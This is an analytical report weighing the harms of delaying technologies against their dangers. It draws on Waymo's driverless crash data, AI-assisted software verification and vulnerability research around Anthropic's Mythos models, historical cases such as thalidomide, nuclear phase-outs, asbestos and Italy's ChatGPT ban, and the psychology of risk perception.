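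Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It publishes its own crash figures, and the latest cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the same distance, that is 841 fewer injury crashes.

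The benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also adjusts for injury crashes unreported to the police, which a federal study put at 32 percent of the total. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

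| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

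The drop in intersection crashes accounts for nearly half of the total reduction. Rear-end crashes fell least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count covers crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver ran into the taxi, which careful driving can only partly prevent.

There were about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few cases, the true rate could be nearly three times as high, but that would still be 85 percent below the benchmark.

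Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers on that measure alone. About 100 people a day die on American roads, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would still have roughly a one in 20 chance of killing nobody over that distance. Waymo therefore gives no separate figure for deaths and says it has not driven far enough to judge them. Its fleet now covers roughly 200 million miles a year, so a comparison may be possible within a year or two.

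### Checks by outsiders, and some objections

Waymo has a stake in these results, but its staff published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash data, which come from federally required reports. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

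TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

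The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo itself reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different years, and Waymo's weighting towards busy streets may explain some of the gap.

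IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. The good record is therefore evidence about Waymo's cars, not driverless cars in general.

The average human driver can be criticised as a low benchmark, because national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving (Goodall 2021). A car that crashes at the average rate is therefore safer than a drunk driver but less safe than a sober one. This objection matters much less for a car 82 percent better than average than for one 10 percent better. The average is arguably the right comparison for estimating the harm from delay anyway, since drunk and distracted people are among those who would otherwise be driving.

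Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that allowed for this, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than those for human drivers overall and 90 percent lower than those for people driving the latest cars. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

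A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, which could lower the injury figures even if the driving were no safer. But crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat. Empty trips also add traffic, but injury crashes would rise only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each human-driven mile.

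### Slightly safer cars now or nearly perfect cars later

In 2017, long before there was a record like this, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND simulated what a demand for near-perfect cars would cost. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios:

- **Early release:** Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10 percent safer than the average driver. By 2035 the cars are about 90 percent safer, and after 40 years they cover 80 percent of all miles. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070.
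- **Late release:** Regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People trust them sooner, so they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070.

The basic sum for any one year is simple:

**Lives saved = road deaths without driverless cars × their share of miles × their safety advantage**

Releasing self-driving cars early saves few lives at first. With 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that cover a tenth of all miles and are 10 percent safer save 370 people a year, while cars that cover 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer save about 26,600. Nearly all of the advantage of early release comes in later decades, because Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve mainly by driving on real roads and that a strict rule would keep them off those roads for 20 years.

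Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and in every one, releasing automated vehicles early saved more lives in the long run than waiting. This result is not decisive, because the scenarios only vary the inputs to one model. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, so users have to supply those guesses.

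Kalra also warned that public anger over a crash could halt the industry and so cause more deaths than anything else. She thought the best time for release was probably somewhere between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company and said he had no influence on the work.

Later data do not fit the learning assumption very well. Waymo already had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, according to a 2024 paper cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The figure has barely changed since, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. Waymo got most of the way to "nearly perfect" with a small fleet, without first needing millions of mediocre cars on public roads.

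A rule that required 75 percent fewer injury crashes would hardly have delayed Waymo, as long as regulators let it collect the evidence on public roads. A rule that required 90 percent fewer would still bar it today, unless the regulator counted only serious injuries. How long a strict standard delays deployment therefore depends a good deal on which crashes it covers.

Driverless cars have also spread far more slowly than in the early scenario. Nobody could buy one in 2020, and Waymo's taxis now cover about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. Regulation can be only part of the reason, since Waymo was already offering rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. If cost or engineering determines how fast driverless cars spread, relaxing the rules would save fewer lives than the simulation suggests.

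### Why California took Waymo off the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the department acted because three Waymos had entered a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction and another had tried to get around police cars slowing traffic in San Francisco. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety".

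Nobody was hurt, and the cars hit nothing. But similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrections, and the cars still entered construction zones afterwards. Waymo has stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, though it still tests its cars on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The rides will not resume until the company can show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

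This is strong precaution applied to one use. Waymo's crash record does little to support the company's case here, because the published comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety, since a car that drives into a closed lane at freeway speed may do so many times without harm and then kill a road worker.

The order also does not affect the rest of Waymo's service, which still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. If regulators stopped those rides too, and average human drivers covered the same 200 million miles a year, the latest rates imply about 620 more injury crashes a year, some 40 of them serious. The real number might be lower, since some passengers would take a bus and professional drivers may be safer than average.

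Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so miles driven on earlier versions are an uncertain guide to the safety of today's cars. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand, though they would start saving lives well before they reached that standard.

### Proofs and repairs for software

In software, the danger comes from attackers who look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. Defenders try to find these flaws first, often by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checking whether it crashes. Fuzzing can miss a flaw that only a very unusual input triggers.

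Formal verification closes that gap with a mathematical proof that covers every input, and a computer checks each step. The drawback has been the labour required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as an answer to AI systems that can easily find and exploit bugs. Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into exact statements and then proved them. The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026)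 that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The guarantee is narrower than a claim that 123 libraries are secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 starting points for tests, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of Linux on RISC-V chips. Most servers and phones use other chips, and a proof about one compiled version does not automatically hold for another. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) had argued a few weeks earlier, in *The proof is in the spec*, that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so deciding what to prove becomes the hard part as proofs get easier to produce.

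A program can also run without crashing and still be insecure, for instance if a shop's website shows one customer another customer's orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these flaws rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such flaws, and the simplest worked best.

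AI has helped with more ordinary repairs. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Finding the flaws also created a danger, because word leaked early and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had heard of no mass exploitation.

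Nobody can tell whether AI prevented a disaster here. The audits may have done so if criminals would soon have found the same flaws. If nobody would have found them for another ten years, the audits caused a frightening week and brought forward a repair that was not yet urgent. The answer also changes as attackers get better tools.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic faced this problem on a larger scale in April 2026 with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

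IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". The hope was that companies with widely used software would fix it before attackers had an equally good model. Defenders outside the programme had to wait, including those running small projects with no security staff.

The size of the chosen defenders' gain is less clear than the publicity suggested. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and separated finding flaws from exploiting them. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

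The evidence on how much frontier models help find software vulnerabilities conflicts. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But the credits also paid for far more searching than usual, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

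The widely used program curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious, both of which save experts' time. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, described a similar benefit and much faster scanning.

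This mixed result makes the restriction look more reasonable, because the clearest improvement was in the skill attackers most need, and defenders outside the programme could still find many flaws with older models. Those defenders lost something by waiting, but probably less than one might infer from the spike in recorded vulnerabilities.

The head start was short. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months is enough time to find many flaws, but each fix must then be installed on the machines that need it.

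### Crashes can be counted, prevented attacks cannot

The benefits of Waymo's taxis are fairly easy to estimate because they can be compared with human drivers, and other road users do not adapt to defeat them. Waymo's software also does not make anyone else a more dangerous driver. In security, a model that helps a defender find a flaw can also help an attacker find it, and it is uncertain even whether the overall effect is good or bad.

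A hypothetical program has 100 hidden flaws. Without AI, attackers exploit 4 of them in a year. With AI, they exploit half of whatever flaws remain.

| Who gets the AI | Flaws fixed before attackers start | Flaws attackers use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 4 |
| Defenders first, then everyone | 80 | 10 |
| Defenders first, with a longer head start | 96 | 2 |
| Attackers only | 0 | 50 |

In this example, delaying the AI for everyone is better than giving defenders a short head start but worse than giving them a long one. The AI makes the program safer only if defenders fix more than 92 of the 100 flaws. If only the careful companies wait and attackers get a similar model elsewhere, the delay is very harmful.

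No real figures exist for most of this table. Researchers can count the vulnerabilities that companies report, but a higher count may mean safer software or just more searching. An attack that never happened leaves no record, and there is no equivalent of the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to compare it with.

A ban on using AI for security work would take the tools away from law-abiding companies, while criminals would ignore it. A slowdown in frontier model development could instead give defenders a longer head start over attackers, if developers everywhere complied and defenders used the time to repair software with the models they already had. Machine-checked proofs would be an especially good use of that time, because a proof that a library cannot crash is of little use to an attacker, even one with a more capable model.

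## What happened when technologies were delayed or banned

Governments have delayed or banned drugs, power stations and software, and researchers have later estimated what people lost. Each estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, and some of these assumptions are much better supported than others.

### American drugs after thalidomide

In the late 1950s, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women thalidomide, a German sedative, for nausea and poor sleep. It caused severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 babies. West Germany had 4,000 to 5,000 of these. The United States, with more than three times as many people, had about 17, because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept sending the application back.

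Kelsey was applying a 1938 law that already required companies to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that a drug worked, and they could no longer start selling one just because the FDA had failed to object in time. The thalidomide case is therefore strong evidence for checking safety before release, but weaker evidence for the stricter rules it inspired.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how those rules affected the introduction of new drugs. Companies introduced about 40 drugs with a new active ingredient a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many they would have introduced without the new law. His prediction stayed near the old level, so he attributed the entire drop to the law.

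Patients would have lost nothing if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman used sales figures to test whether they were, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing a new drug once they learned that it didn't work. He found little sign that doctors had been dropping new drugs in this way before 1962, and concluded that the 1962 law had kept out good drugs along with bad ones. He estimated that, on balance, the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

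His prediction is the weak point. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide would have made companies more careful under any law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas allowed for this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have declined as British research did, the new rules roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. That is still a large increase, but the law would then explain only part of the decline.

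Peltzman probably also overrated the older drugs. The 1962 law led the FDA to review products it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these ineffective drugs for years, so steady sales were poor evidence that a drug worked.

Individual examples of "drug lag" can mislead too. William Wardell, the pharmacologist who popularised the phrase, estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In the mid-1970s its maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged patients' eyes, blinding some of them. Similar drugs turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks, so Wardell was probably right that people died because of the delay, even though practolol was a poor example.

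### Nuclear power in Japan and Germany

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors over the next few years. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 percent in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that the higher prices reduced electricity use and that very cold weather killed more people where prices had risen more.

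Neidell and colleagues estimated that Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident caused 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities. Those cities held 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country were similar. Neidell and colleagues compared their estimate with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

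That comparison is irrelevant because closing reactors could not save people the accident had already harmed. The study does not estimate the relevant figure, which is the number of deaths the shutdown prevented by averting future accidents.

Higher prices may also not be the only cause of the extra deaths. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) that those campaigns raised mortality, particularly on very hot days. The deaths would still be a consequence of the shutdown, but Japan could have prevented some of them without restarting any reactors, for example by helping old people with their heating bills.

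In response to Fukushima, Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version estimated about $12 billion a year and 1,100 deaths.

The counterfactual here is more detailed than Peltzman's. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), the economists trained a machine learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output. They then ran the model as if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

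Jarvis and colleagues argue that Germany's nuclear phase-out would be worth its cost only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of an accident. A rough calculation supports them. If a bad accident cost €200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, closing the eight reactors that Germany shut in 2011 would be justified only if together they would otherwise have had such an accident every 25 to 67 years. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on that scale. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 900 years.

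The sum leaves out the cost of storing nuclear waste and the chance of a worse accident, but those would have to be very large to close the gap. The result also depends on Germany having kept its coal plants running while it closed its reactors. If it had closed the coal plants first, leaving nuclear power would have done far less damage.

Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power station.

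### A century of warnings about asbestos

The victims of too little precaution can be just as hard to see at first as the victims of too much. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had sharp, glass-like particles and injured workers who breathed it. Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which cites both dates, put British deaths from asbestos at about 3,000 a year and projected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in Western Europe over the following 35 years.

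In *Asbestos*, from the same collection, Gee and Greenberg describe a London hospital surgeon who died at 47 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the hospital. They also quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that people had "badly missed" opportunities to prevent asbestos disease.

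*The precautionary principle*, a review by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, reports a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. That is about 1,200 victims for each year of delay.

The estimate has a similar weakness to the studies of excessive caution, because it seems to count only one side of the tradeoff. Some people might have died in crashes without asbestos brake linings, as Wiener suggested, or in fires without asbestos insulation. But those deaths would probably have been far fewer than 34,000, particularly as manufacturers found substitutes for most uses.

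Deane's evidence in 1898 would have justified ventilation and dust control in asbestos factories, though hardly a ban on asbestos. The two factory measures would have cost owners some money and their customers very little.

The European Environment Agency added more cases in 2013, including leaded petrol. American doctors had warned in 1925 that the lead would slowly poison the public, but oil companies went on selling leaded petrol for cars for more than half a century, and it damaged children's brains. As with asbestos, the early warnings described a plausible harm that nobody had yet measured, and companies treated the lack of proof as permission to continue.

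All the case studies in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, are about missed dangers, so they can't show how often precaution is a mistake. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The agency did accept in its conclusions that regulators have to balance the harm of being too restrictive against the harm of being too permissive.

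### Counting the false alarms

To fill that gap, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, went looking for needless precautions. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 environmental and health cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. They then checked each one against scientific reviews, using these categories:

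| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence shows a hazard and that people or nature were exposed to it. | Acid rain |
| Jury still out | The evidence is uncertain or in dispute. | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised the alarm, but no regulator acted. | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others. | Nuclear power |
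| Risk-risk tradeoff | Action against one danger could create another. | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | Regulators acted, and later evidence gave high confidence that the danger did not exist. | Saccharin |

About a third of the cases Hansen and Tickner reviewed were real risks, another third were undecided, and only four were false alarms. They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and is no reason to avoid precaution.

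The conclusion is too strong. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. In one case, the review accepted an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that dioxin had endangered them. In others, it treated a statistical association as proof of cause. If all the undecided cases eventually turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to more than 30 out of 88. Karipidis and colleagues (2024), in a review for the World Health Organization, found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so at least one of these cases now looks less undecided.

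A more serious difficulty is that the review's test for a false alarm is whether the feared danger was real, while critics of precaution mostly ask whether the measure did more harm than good. Nuclear accidents and useless drugs are real dangers, so neither Germany's reactor closures nor the 1962 drug law would count as a false alarm, however many people they harmed. The list also includes only cases that somebody complained about, so it misses drugs that no company ever developed, because nobody complains about losing them.

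Of the four false alarms, only food irradiation looks much like holding back a technology. The FDA was reluctant to allow irradiation, which kills germs that cause food poisoning. Saccharin got a warning label, and in another case the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it feared a crop disease.

The fourth was the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. A new strain had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died, and the government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

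In hindsight the campaign was a mistake, but it may have been a sensible decision at the time. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $7 billion and $3.9 billion. On economic grounds alone, a perfectly effective vaccine would have been worth buying if the chance of another such pandemic was above 2 to 4 percent. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. That would have spared people the side effects, but officials worried that they couldn't distribute the doses in time.

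Nitrites in cured meat can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning, so both allowing and banning them were dangerous. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture rejected a ban and instead required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add an ingredient, similar or identical to vitamin C, that blocks the reaction that forms these chemicals. Within a year after inspections began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of them. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call this smart management of risks.

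### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best-known study of an AI ban is about Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Within three weeks of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. They compared about 1,800 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France.

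The 50 percent drop was in the chance that a programmer published a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell from only 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent. The uncertainty range for that drop is roughly 10 to 90 percent. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and nothing changed for programmers who listed no employer or other organisation on their profiles.

A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it, and this time found no significant overall effect on output. On an average day, about 23 percent of users did some productive work on the site. The results make it unlikely that the ban reduced this share by more than about 4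 percent of its value.

For the first two working days of the ban, programmers with newer accounts were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise, but acknowledge that it may instead have distracted them. More experienced programmers closed fewer bug reports and similar tasks, so they may have lost some useful help.

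The ban was also easy to get round. On Monday 3 April, the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, which also get round blocks, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The study measures the effect of an easily evaded ban on one product, the ChatGPT of early 2023, over four days in the week before Easter. It is very weak evidence of what a company would lose today from giving up AI altogether.

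### Apps lost after Europe's privacy law

A longer study suggests that digital rules can do more damage through products that never appear. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half.

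Most of the apps that left had few users, so losing them did little harm. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If one new app in 1,000 becomes popular, a fall from 100,000 new apps to 50,000 means 50 fewer popular ones. Janssen and colleagues modeled how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter the market, and estimated that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

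The study had no good comparison group, since developers sell the same apps in Europe and elsewhere. Google was also removing poor-quality apps around that time, which may account for part of the fall. The estimate of consumers' losses depends on the model and leaves out the value of the privacy that people gained. Download figures overstate how much an app was worth to its users if it made money by selling their locations.

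### American limits on frontier models in 2026

The US government held back frontier models twice in June 2026, both times because officials feared that hackers would use them. Within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 and a stronger cybersecurity model, Mythos 5, Anthropic took both offline to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the order as an abrupt export ban.

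On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI expected to offer the model more widely within weeks and did not want such a process to become the norm.

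Officials were making these decisions largely without settled rules. An executive order earlier in June had set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, but nobody had yet worked out the details. The government vetted OpenAI's customers one at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). In mid-July the administration was still dictating who could use new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). By October it had not published its framework, and Conner could not tell which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

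Nobody seems to have measured the benefits lost or the harms prevented by these limits. The lost benefits probably included some security repairs, because defenders, like everyone else, lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, though they still had older models. People who wanted a new model's help with writing or programming could use a competitor's product or wait. A VPN would not have restored access, because Anthropic had switched the models off instead of blocking one country.

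Researchers could still estimate part of the effect by comparing how quickly companies that got access early and late repaired their software, much as Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians with their neighbours. But officials presumably approved the most important companies first, and those tend to have the best security teams, so they might have made repairs faster anyway. The companies would also have to share records that they usually keep secret, and the study would not measure the attacks that the limits prevented.

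The episode was also much milder than a slowdown, because the government controlled who could use finished models but did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from training stronger ones.

A permanent approval system may follow. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and that Anthropic's Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release. The administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI". Critics of the proposals fear that startups would struggle with a process that the largest companies can easily afford. If they are right, the losses may resemble Europe's missing apps more than the two weeks without Mythos 5.

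### From past bans to advanced AI

Early estimates of the harm done by precaution deserve some suspicion. The 50 percent fall in Italy did not appear in a larger sample, the German figure shrank between drafts, and a comparison with Britain suggested that the law caused much less of the decline in new drugs than Peltzman had claimed. Even so, precaution did real harm in Germany and in American medicine. Governments could learn about such harm much sooner if they decided what to measure before imposing a restriction. The United States missed a chance to do this in June 2026.

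A slowdown in frontier model development would be harder to study than any of these cases. Economists could estimate what German reactors would have produced because the reactors already existed. A slowdown would delay systems that nobody has built, so researchers would have to extrapolate from past progress, as Peltzman did. Later economists could also compare America with Britain, but no such comparison would be possible if every country slowed down together, as many advocates want.

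Researchers also chose most of these cases because they already knew the outcomes. *Late lessons* collects warnings that proved right, and the false-alarm review starts from complaints that regulators had overreacted. To learn how often precaution is worthwhile, researchers would have to follow up a representative sample of past warnings, including forgotten ones. Without that, nobody can tell from history whether a new warning about AI is more likely to resemble the one about asbestos or the one about saccharin.

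None of these technologies seemed able to end humanity. Asbestos killed hundreds of thousands of people, but governments could still ban it. The record is most useful for judging a ban on one AI product or an approval rule, where the mistakes would probably be similar. Patients might wait too long for a good tool, or a bad one might injure workers for years before anyone acts. There are no past cases of human extinction to count, and even a long list of false alarms about food and medicine would be little help in estimating how likely it is.

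## Surveys and experiments on how people weigh delay against danger

Most Germans supported closing their reactors even though the coal plants that replaced them polluted the air and killed people. People often seem to mind the harm a technology does more than the harm of going without it. Psychologists have tried to explain this tendency, and some philosophers think it can be justified.

### Why the dangers of waiting are easy to miss

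Strong precaution may rule out every option, yet many people find it helpful. Sunstein thinks its guidance seems clear to them because they notice only some of the dangers, which he attributes to five habits of mind.

People may weigh danger more heavily than delay partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something far more than they like gaining the same thing. They tend to see an injury from a faulty AI tool as a loss, but a death that happened because no tool existed as only a missed gain. Many people also believe that nature is benign, so they are more wary of a new drug than of the disease it treats.

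People judge dangers partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Plane crashes are memorable, so they worry people more than heat waves do. People may also neglect probability when an outcome is frightening. In one experiment that Sunstein cites, students would pay about $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only about $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

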